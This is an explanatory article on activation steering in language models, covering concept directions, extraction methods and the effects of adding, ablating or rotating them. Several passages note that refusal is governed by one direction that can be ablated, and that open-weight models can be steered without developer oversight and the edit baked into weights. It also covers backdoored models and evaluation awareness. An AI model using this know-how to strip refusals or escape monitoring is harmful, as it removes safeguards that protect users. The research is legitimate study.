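# Steering language models through their internal concept directions, and what it means for open-weight models

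## What does it mean that a concept is a direction inside a model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers. Activation steering, or steering, changes what the model writes by changing these numbers while the model runs. Many concepts, such as a cheerful mood, the French language or the refusal of a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of those lists. Someone who knows a concept's direction and has access to the numbers can strengthen or weaken the concept without retraining the model.

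Few people can access the numbers inside a model that runs on a company's servers. But some developers publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. Someone who downloads one of these open-weight models can steer it for any purpose, including one the developer trained it to refuse.

### From a sentence to the next word

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Taiwan is", a transformer first splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table learned during training. howardhsuuu (2026) runs this sentence through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose embeddings have 768 numbers each, in *Day 3｜模型裡真的存在「概念」嗎？*, a Chinese-language tutorial. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical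 Framework for Transformer Circuits* that embeddings in large models can have tens of thousands of numbers.

The five lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the list at "is" can include information computed at "Taiwan" and "capital". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately, and much factual recall seems to happen there.

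Neither part overwrites the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it, entry by entry, to what is already there. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the activation h after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

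h(ℓ) = embedding + all attention updates up to layer ℓ + all MLP updates up to layer ℓ

After the last layer, a table turns the activation at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. In the example, "Taipei" should score near the top. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts over for the next one.

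Steering depends on each layer adding its output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. If a person adds a list of numbers halfway up the stack, the later layers process it together with everything else in the stream, and nothing marks it as coming from outside the model.

### Vectors and projection

A concept may be spread across many of the 768 numbers rather than having one of its own. Researchers have found some individual units, or neurons, that match a single concept, but most respond strongly to several unrelated ones. In the residual stream, the entries are also only one possible choice of axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before, so a concept may lie at any angle to those axes.

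A list of numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction, in a space with one dimension for each entry. The smaller the angle between two vectors, the more similar their directions, and at a right angle neither extends along the other at all. The projection of one vector onto another measures how far the first extends along the second. If the second has length 1, the projection is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

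Suppose activations had only two entries, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponded to a formal tone and (0.8, −0.6) to French. Both directions have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Let the activation for some token be (2, 1).

- Its projection on "formal" is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- Its projection on "French" is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.

The activation is two parts formal and one part French, which neither entry shows by itself. Adding three more units of "formal", 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4). Its projection on "formal" rises from 2 to 5, while its projection on "French" stays at 1. If the directions stand for these concepts, the text should become more formal and stay as French as it was.

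If the two directions had not been at a right angle, pushing towards formality would also have changed the amount of French. Real models probably cannot avoid this. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions that are all at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between concepts.

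### The linear representation hypothesis

The two-number picture assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that models represent high-level concepts as directions that can be scaled and added. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, split the hypothesis into two properties in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). "Intensity as scaling" means the strength of a concept is the length of the activation along the concept's direction. "Composition as addition" means concepts combine by adding their vectors. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes Olah's examples. The vector for informal feedback is the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. If a text is probably, but not certainly, about Monday, the model adds the Monday vector at a smaller scale.

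In symbols, with φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the directions and α₁, α₂ for their strengths in a given text,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an even simpler version, in which the activation is the sum of one vector per concept.

People mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form covers every concept in the model, while the weak form covers only some. People also disagree about what "linear" should require. Olah distinguishes the claim that concepts scale and add from the claim that each occupies a single dimension, and considers the first much deeper. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.

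The idea that concepts are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a method that assigns each word one fixed vector, and found that arithmetic on the vectors captured some analogies. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The step from "woman" to "man" is nearly the same vector as the step from "queen" to "king", which suggests there is a direction for gender. But word2vec has no layers and its vectors don't change with context, so the result might have been specific to it.

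Researchers extended the idea to deep networks with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to tell whether a concept is present. In the simplest case, it projects the activation onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold. If such a simple classifier works, the model must represent the concept in a fairly simple way. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) lists parts of speech, named entities, and facts about space and time among the things that probes have recovered. In an example from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a weighted sum of the entries in the activation gives the log-odds that the output will be French. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found what they called a truth direction. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, one linear probe separated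 true statements from false ones across diverse topics.

A good probe shows that information can be read from inside the model, but the model may not use it. To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Much of the history of steering consists of such attempts.

### A short history of steering

Steering began with images. By 2016 researchers could make a face in a generated picture smile by shifting the network's internal vector along a "smile" direction. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats the "sentiment neuron" of 2017 as the parallel in text. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI fixed the value of that single unit to push the generated text towards the sentiment they wanted.

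The methods that followed were laborious. The Plug and Play Language Model of 2020 needed a separate classifier for each attribute to adjust the model's activations as it generated text. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted "latent steering vectors" that could make a frozen model produce a chosen sentence almost word for word, but they had to run a separate optimisation for each vector.

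Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the search. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a new text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL brought wedding words into more than 90% of the continuations, compared with about 2% without it.

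In the same year, Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted a model towards truthful answers, and Andy Zou and colleagues gave the field its other name, representation engineering. In December, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) published *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used a chat model that Meta had trained for safety instead of an older model, and averaged over many pairs of prompts instead of using a single pair. One of their vectors stood for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the user believes. When they asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with the vector added and recommended a balanced diet with it subtracted.

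The field then grew fast. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and counted over 100 from the preceding year. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction governs much of a chat model's refusal behaviour, and a good part of the safety debate now depends on this finding.

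This evidence makes a reasonable case for the weak form of the hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* also reports a theoretical argument that training on next-token prediction, together with a built-in bias of the training algorithm, pushes models towards linear representations. Still, it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there is direct evidence against it as a general law, such as Hewitt's single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. But Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only enough approximate linearity, in enough places, for a push to have a predictable effect.

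### Reading, writing and access

Researchers can use the same direction to read a concept or to write it. They read it by projecting the model's activation onto the direction, which measures how strongly the concept is present without affecting the output. Writing, or steering, means changing the activation along that direction. A direction that works well for one use may not work for the other. For example, a direction that separates true from false statements very well may have little effect on the output when added to the activation.

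The two familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting changes the input, for example by adding the instruction "answer formally". Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples. Steering changes the model's intermediate computations as it runs, and leaves the prompt and the weights as they are.

| | What it changes | What a person needs | How to undo it |
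|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the input text | a way to send text | send a different prompt |
| Reading a direction | nothing | a view of the activations | nothing to undo |
| Steering | the activations, during a run | control over the activations | stop adding the vector |
| Fine-tuning | the weights | the weights, or a training service from the host | restore a saved copy |

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. They send and receive text through an interface that usually does not expose the model's activations. Only the developer can read those activations and change them to steer the model, unless it builds a tool that lets customers do so.

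These limits don't apply to open-weight models, because the model runs entirely on the user's own hardware. Panickssery and colleagues loaded Llama 2 with a standard software library and changed the program to save activations and add vectors to them. Making one vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. They needed no special permission from the developer to do this, and the developer could not monitor their work.

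Anyone who holds a model's weights can also make the change permanent. An MLP layer has a bias, a list of constants that is stored in the weights and added to every output. Wehner and colleagues observe that adding the steering vector to this bias once has the same effect as adding it to the activations on every run. In a recent case, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was told to make the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics, and it wrote a short program that changed some of Qwen's weights without any training. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit, which many readers took for a new kind of programming, amounts to steering. It pushes the activations along one fixed direction, built to isolate Qwen's habit of repeating itself. Unlike the push from a bias, which is constant, this one varies in strength with the current activations.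 Once either kind of push is in the weights, the model runs on ordinary software, and its owner can share it with people who have never heard of steering.

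## How is the direction for a concept found?

To steer a model towards a formal tone, a researcher first has to find the vector for "formal", which isn't labelled in the weights. Nearly every method starts from examples. The researcher collects texts that show the concept and texts that don't, runs them through the model, and saves one activation per text from a chosen layer. A calculation then turns the two groups of activations into one direction. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the common methods differ mainly in how many examples they use, which layer and token they read, and how they process the activations afterwards. The choice of activations often matters more than the calculation, although researchers have given the calculation most of their attention.

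### Difference in means

The simplest calculation averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Suppose activations had three entries, and a researcher ran two formal and two informal texts through the model.

- The formal texts give (3, 3, 0) and (5, 3, 2), with mean (4, 3, 1).
- The informal texts give (0, −1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), with mean (1, −1, 1).

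The difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The formal texts have projections of 4.2 and 5.4 on this direction, and the informal ones have −0.8 and 0.4, so the direction separates the groups well.

The third entry varies between the two formal texts, perhaps because one is about law and the other about cooking. But it averages 1 in both groups, so it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. With a single pair of texts, it may not cancel. Subtracting (0, −1, 1) from (5, 3, 2) gives (5, 4, 1), and steering with that vector would also change the third entry. This is the advantage of averaging over many pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues did with Llama 2, over using a single pair like "Love" and "Hate". *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 examples of each kind.

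Averaging can't remove something that accompanies the concept in all the examples. If every formal text were about law, the vector for formality would also capture the topic of law. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods. As a control, they split the same examples into two groups at random instead of by label and compute the difference in means again. Any effect this vector has on the model can't be due to the concept.

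The calculation also produces a separate vector for every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose among them. Some try the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes others who use a statistical measure, such as the similarity between candidates.

### Principal components

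Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Andy Zou and colleagues used it in their 2023 work on representation engineering. They applied it to differences between pairs, with each pair made up of one text with the concept and one without. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences, the method looks for the unit vector v that makes this sum as large as possible:

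(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + …

Pairing the four texts in the order above gives the differences (3, 4, −1) and (3, 4, 1). Their first two entries match, and their third entries cancel. The sum of squared projections is 50 along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and only 2 along the third axis, so the top component is the same formal direction as before.

The two methods can give different directions. If the researcher pairs the texts the other way round, the differences are (1, 4, −1) and (5, 4, 1). Their mean is still (3, 4, 0), but the top component changes to about (0.66, 0.75, 0.05). PCA also doesn't determine the sign, because v and −v give the same sum. Researchers choose the sign by checking which end goes with the concept.

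Standard PCA first subtracts the average from the data. In the first pairing, this would remove the concept itself, (3, 4, 0), and the top component would be the irrelevant third axis. This is less of a problem with real examples, probably because they vary in how strongly they show the concept. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, subtract the average difference first and still get their best results from PCA.

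### Linear and logistic probes

A probe's weights are also a direction. Logistic regression, the usual choice, estimates the probability that a text is formal from its activation h:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct answer. With c = 1 for a formal text and c = 0 for an informal one, the loss is

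−Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

The steering vector is w, scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. Linear regression is similar, but fits w · h + b directly to the labels 0 and 1.

A probe gives the most weight to whatever separates the groups most reliably, which may not be where their averages differ most. In the example, the second entry is 3 in every formal text and −1 in every informal one, while the first entry varies within both groups. The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the groups therefore relies mostly on the second entry. It points along (0.24, 0.94, −0.24), about 26 degrees away from the difference in means. This direction is better for telling the four texts apart, but it could be worse for steering because it also puts some weight on the third entry, which the model may use for something unrelated to tone.

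Kenneth Li and colleagues combined the two methods in their 2023 work on truthfulness. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and the researchers trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and steered the model by shifting those heads' outputs along the difference in means.

### Recursive Feature Machines

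A concept may depend on the activations in a way that no weighted sum captures. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) therefore first fits a more flexible predictor, then extracts a direction from it. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) applied RFMs to language models. *Science* published a later version in February 2026 as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

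The predictor comes from kernel regression, which judges a new activation by its distance from the labelled ones:

f(h) = α₁K(h₁, h) + α₂K(h₂, h) + …

K(hᵢ, h) = exp(−√((hᵢ − h)ᵀ M (hᵢ − h)) / L)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the training activations. K is close to 1 for activations that are near each other and close to 0 for those far apart, and L sets how quickly K falls with distance. M is a square table of numbers that sets how much each direction counts towards that distance.

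1. Start with the M that gives ordinary distance, in which all directions count equally.
2. Choose the weights α so that f matches the labels, 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it.
3. At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇f, the vector that points the way f rises fastest. Multiply each gradient by itself to make a square table, and average the tables. This average gradient outer product becomes the new M: (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ.
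4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds.

Each round refines the predictor for the next. If f hardly changes along the third entry in the formal-tone example, the new M gives that entry little weight, so it has little effect on the next predictor. After the last round, the steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is the unit vector v that maximizes the average of (∇f(hᵢ) · v)². This average has the same form as the sum in PCA, with gradients in place of differences.

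For the *Science* version, the team searched for 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), places that someone loves (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). To find the direction for "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026). The directions also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. The team also used its method to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model makes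 up. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

### Features of a sparse autoencoder

With the methods so far, the researcher picks a concept and then looks for its direction. A sparse autoencoder reverses the order. It learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher looks for the concept in the dictionary afterwards. In the basic design, an encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list a, and a decoder rebuilds h from it:

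a = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

Training reduces the error of the rebuilt activation while keeping most entries of a at or near zero. Each entry of a is a feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the activation. This column can serve as a steering vector. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their Claude models, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

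Finding the right feature takes work. The autoencoder that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 131,072 of them. One can search written descriptions of the features, or return to two sets of example texts and score each feature by how well it tells them apart. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives one such score:

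s = |mean in set A − mean in set B| / (variance in A + variance in B)

A feature scores high if its average differs between the sets and its values vary little within each. In an interview with MIT News, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, a co-author of the *Science* paper, compares the whole approach to fishing for one species with a big net. The method also requires an autoencoder trained for the model being steered, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* concludes that the method has not shown a clear advantage in comparable settings.

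An autoencoder can also filter the activations that the other methods use. Zhao and colleagues rewrote each activation using only the features that differed most between the two sets, then computed the difference in means as usual. They tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each. Steering success rose from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for cooperation with other AIs, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. This is modest evidence, because the new figures are the best of four settings and a single answer changes a figure by two percentage points. When they used a linear probe instead of the difference in means, the same filter cut success on cooperation with other AIs from 24% to 12% at best.

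*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains an autoencoder on steering vectors instead of activations. It pairs each token's activation from one set of texts with the nearest activation from a second set, and trains on the differences. This is meant to separate the concepts that a single steering vector mixes.

### Vectors learned by gradient descent

A vector from any of these methods summarises activations that the model computed while reading. Nothing in the calculation tests what the model writes once someone adds the vector. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model itself, can optimise for that directly. The researcher freezes the weights, adds a vector v to the activations, and adjusts v step by step to make example texts with the concept more probable. The quantity to minimise is

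−Σ log p(next token | text so far, with v added)

Nishant Subramani and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to reproduce single sentences. Yang and colleagues tested newer versions, including RePS and HyperSteer, that learn a vector for a whole concept. RePS learns from pairs of better and worse responses. HyperSteer trains a separate network to turn a written description of a concept into a vector, so a new concept needs no new examples.

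Learned vectors tend to make the model express the concept more strongly than difference in means does. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the target concept. Difference in means raised the average by 0.31, a vector trained on the formula above by 0.71, and RePS by 0.92. Most of these methods used 72 pairs of examples for each concept. With only a few examples, difference in means keeps a larger share of its effect than learned vectors do.

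A learned vector may also have little to do with how the model represents the concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) tested how well directions learned by gradient descent, using a fine-tuning method called ReFT, could detect concepts in the model's activations. Averaged over layers, their accuracy was 68% to 74%, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for RFM directions. ReFT still steered well on many of the same tasks, so its training had found directions that produced the right text but were poor at detecting the concept.

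### How much the calculation matters

The same experiments allow a direct comparison of three ways to extract a vector. Hsu and colleagues steered four models on 11 tasks, such as writing C++ code, making a text's tone more positive and refusing toxic requests. They added each vector at one fixed strength per task. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Model | Difference in means | Logistic regression | RFM | Random direction |
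|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 66.3 | 65.1 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.6 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.8 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 22.9 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction scored about 32%, no better than the unsteered model, so the direction has to be related to the concept. But no way of calculating it is best on all four models, and on the three larger ones the methods score within four points of each other. Three of the developers of the RFM steering method co-wrote this comparison, so there is little reason to suspect a bias against RFM.

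### Which activations to read

Sometimes the vector is poor because the researcher read the activation at the wrong position in the text. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the direction that separates test questions from real use. Reading the activation at a fixed position often captured padding (filler tokens that bring texts to equal length) or the end-of-text marker. The solution was to find the closing bracket of the multiple-choice answer for each model and read the activation there.

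Even a sensible choice of token can fail. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) re-examined the 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompts ask for thoughts on general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness". Half of them open with a prefix that activates the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The earlier RFM work had read the activation at the closing marker. The new paper kept the prompts and the RFM calculation and changed only the token.

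| Token read | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

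Taking the vector from two tokens before the closing marker, instead of from the marker itself, raised success from about 10% to about 75% for fears but lowered it from 99% to 73% for moods. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards a fear of bacteria and asked for the scariest thing in the world. With the vector from the closing marker, the model described a never-ending nightmare full of its own screams. With a better choice of token, it named tapeworms in contaminated water. The first vector seems to have captured fear but not what was feared.

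No single token suits every concept, and the best one may differ from layer to layer. With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore use the model's attention, which at each layer gives every token a set of weights over the tokens up to that point. At each layer, they pick whichever of the four tokens puts the most weight on the prefix, since that token should carry the most information about the concept. Average success rose from 49.3% to 78.2%.

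The other calculations gained from this too. Difference in means rose from 42.1% to 74.4%, less than four points behind RFM. Linear regression gained the least and reached only 50.8%.

These percentages are somewhat generous. The steered model answered five questions per concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each answer as on or off the concept, and the researchers kept the best mark from several steering strengths. A user with one fixed strength should expect lower percentages. The same rule applied to every row of the table, so it does not explain the gaps between tokens.

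The model had usable directions for most fears, but someone who had tested only the closing marker might have concluded that it didn't. Failed steering is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks a direction, because the extraction method may have missed it.

The second half of the method changes the labels. A probe or an RFM normally treats every prompt with the prefix as an equally good example of the concept. But an instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes should strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" and barely affect the answer to "What color is the sky?" Davarmanesh and colleagues replace the label 1 with the attention weight that the chosen token puts on the prefix, so weak examples count for less. This raised average success from 78.2% to 94.8% with RFM, and from 50.8% to 83.5% with linear regression. They had tried more steering strengths with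 the new labels, but when both versions used the same range, the new labels still did better in four of the five classes. On Llama-3.1-70B with the original 400 prompts, however, the new labels did worse than the plain ones, at 72.5% compared with 83.0%. With three times as many prompts, the new labels were about a point ahead.

The choice of example texts matters as well as the choice of token. To make a model use lots of emoji, a researcher could collect answers full of emoji and average their activations. Or they could write a prompt that demands emoji and take the activations at its last token, before the model has answered. Ye and colleagues compared such choices on three open-weight models, using the same steering method throughout. Their targets included ordinary things such as cats and coffee, speaking styles, refusal, and nonsense answers. Reading the last token of the prompt gave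 an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for averaging over finished answers.

Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the useful signal is strongest when the model is about to produce the behaviour. Tasks such as "give the opposite of *big*" allow a cleaner test, because the work is over once the answer appears. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors taken from text that already contained it. The success rate of the second kind also fell by 3 to 22 percentage points when the researchers removed the part along the "about to answer" direction. Ye and colleagues note that Runjin Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2025 study of a few personality traits.

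The activation just before an answer also reflects the user's question and the opening words of the reply, which have nothing to do with the concept. To remove their influence, Ye and colleagues run each prompt a second time without the instruction and the worked examples, but with the same final question and opening words. They subtract the second activation from the first and average the differences. This is still a difference in means, but the texts in each pair match more closely. Compared with ordinary contrasting examples, the method raised the success rate from 60% to 86% on Gemma-2-9B and from 35% to 55% on Llama-3.1-8B. All four figures use the best layer and strength the researchers found.

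## What happens when a direction is added or removed?

Once researchers have a direction, they can add it to the model's activations or remove it from them. The formal direction from the earlier example is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the activation for the current token is h = (2, 1, 3), and its third entry represents the subject of the text, such as law or cooking. The projection of h on v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the length of h is √(4 + 1 + 9) ≈ 3.74.

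### Addition and ablation

Addition uses the formula

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With α = 5, the new activation is (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3). Its projection on "formal" rises from 2 to 7, its length grows from 3.74 to 7.68, and the entry for the subject stays at 3.

Directional ablation subtracts whatever the activation already has along v:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

This gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has a projection of 0. The two informal texts in the earlier example had projections of −0.8 and 0.4, so the ablated activation is about as formal as theirs. Making it unusually informal would take a larger subtraction. Researchers often repeat the ablation at every layer because later layers can add the direction back to the residual stream.

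Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour. If adding v makes the model answer a casual question formally, v is enough. Ablating a direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose a user asks for a formal letter while v is ablated. If the letter comes out chatty, formality depends on v, but if it is still formal, the model has another way of being formal. The refusal direction passed both tests in the 2024 experiments by Andy Arditi and colleagues.

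Both tests need a control, because a large enough push in any direction will change the text. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used this control on 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The team tried to switch the backdoors off by steering along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had published for catching such models. The probe direction worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

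### Angle and length

Addition turns an activation h towards v and usually makes it longer. The cosine of the angle between h and v is h's projection onto v divided by h's length. The addition raised this cosine from 2 / 3.74 = 0.53 to 7 / 7.68 = 0.91, reducing the angle from 58 to 24 degrees.

The same addition turns a long activation less than a short one. The activation (20, 10, 30) points the same way as (2, 1, 3) but is ten times as long, so adding the same five units turns it by only 6 degrees. One steering strength can therefore turn one token's activation a lot and the next token's only slightly. A strength that works in one model or layer is also a poor guide to what will work in another.

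Norm-preserving rotation separates the two effects ("norm" is another word for length). It turns the activation to a chosen angle and keeps its length:

h′ = r(γv + √(1 − γ²) w)

Here r is the original length, γ is the cosine of the target angle, and w is the part of h at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. The table compares a rotation to 24 degrees with the other operations.

| Operation | Result | Projection on "formal" | Length | Angle to "formal" |
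|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3.74 | 58° |
| Addition, strength 5 | (5, 5, 3) | 7 | 7.68 | 24° |
| Rotation to the same angle | (2.44, 2.44, 1.46) | 3.41 | 3.74 | 24° |
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 3.16 | 90° |

Comparing addition with rotation at the same angle tests whether changing an activation's length matters. The argument for rotation is that concepts lie in the activation's angle, so changing its length can only do harm. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) examined both claims on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

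Probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment worked almost as well when trained on activations scaled to length 1, which preserves only their direction, as when trained on the original activations. Probes trained on the lengths alone gave results close to guessing.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared two ways of steering models to the same angle: rotation and addition. For addition, they chose a separate strength for each token to reach the target angle and let the activation's length grow. They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words of ordinary text. At steep angles, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did and reduced accuracy more on a general-knowledge test. When they rotated to a cosine of 0.7 and then made each activation 20% longer, perplexity fell by a factor of about 1.8 compared with plain rotation. Scores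 for the target concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

They suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited room. In the table, rotation cuts the entry for the subject from 3 to 1.46, because making the activation more formal without lengthening it shrinks everything else in it. Lengthening the activation restores some of that room.

This remains a hypothesis, and one of the study's comparisons complicates it. Adding the same multiple of v to every token and then shrinking the results back to their original lengths made the models behave much as they did under plain addition. So keeping the length fixed does not always hurt, and it did the most harm when the method also forced every token to the same steep angle. The study steered one layer per model, tried only four length settings and gives no rule for choosing a length in a new model.

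### Too little and too much strength

Adding a direction with too little strength leaves the model's output unchanged. In the example, adding 0.5 units of "formal" moves the projection from 2 to 2.5, which may make "regarding" slightly more likely relative to "about" without changing which word the model writes.

Adding too much of a direction makes the concept almost all of the activation. Adding 50 units, for example, gives (32, 41, 3), which has a length of 52, and the subject accounts for almost none of it. At this point a model tends to return to the concept whatever the question, and then to repeat itself or write nonsense. Even the strength of 5 raised the projection to 7, above the 5.4 of the most formal example text. A strength of 2.8 would have raised it to 4.8, the average for the formal texts.

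Between these extremes there is usually a range in which the behaviour changes and the text stays readable. Researchers find it by trying several strengths, but it can be narrow or missing. Harabor and colleagues found no single push that switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage, because a model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good answer.

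### Steering only under a condition

Uniform steering pushes every token of every answer, even when the projection is already high enough. A simple alternative is to set a target for the projection and add only what is missing. With a target of 4.8, the activation (2, 1, 3), whose projection is 2, gets 2.8 units of "formal", and an activation with a projection of 5.4 gets none.

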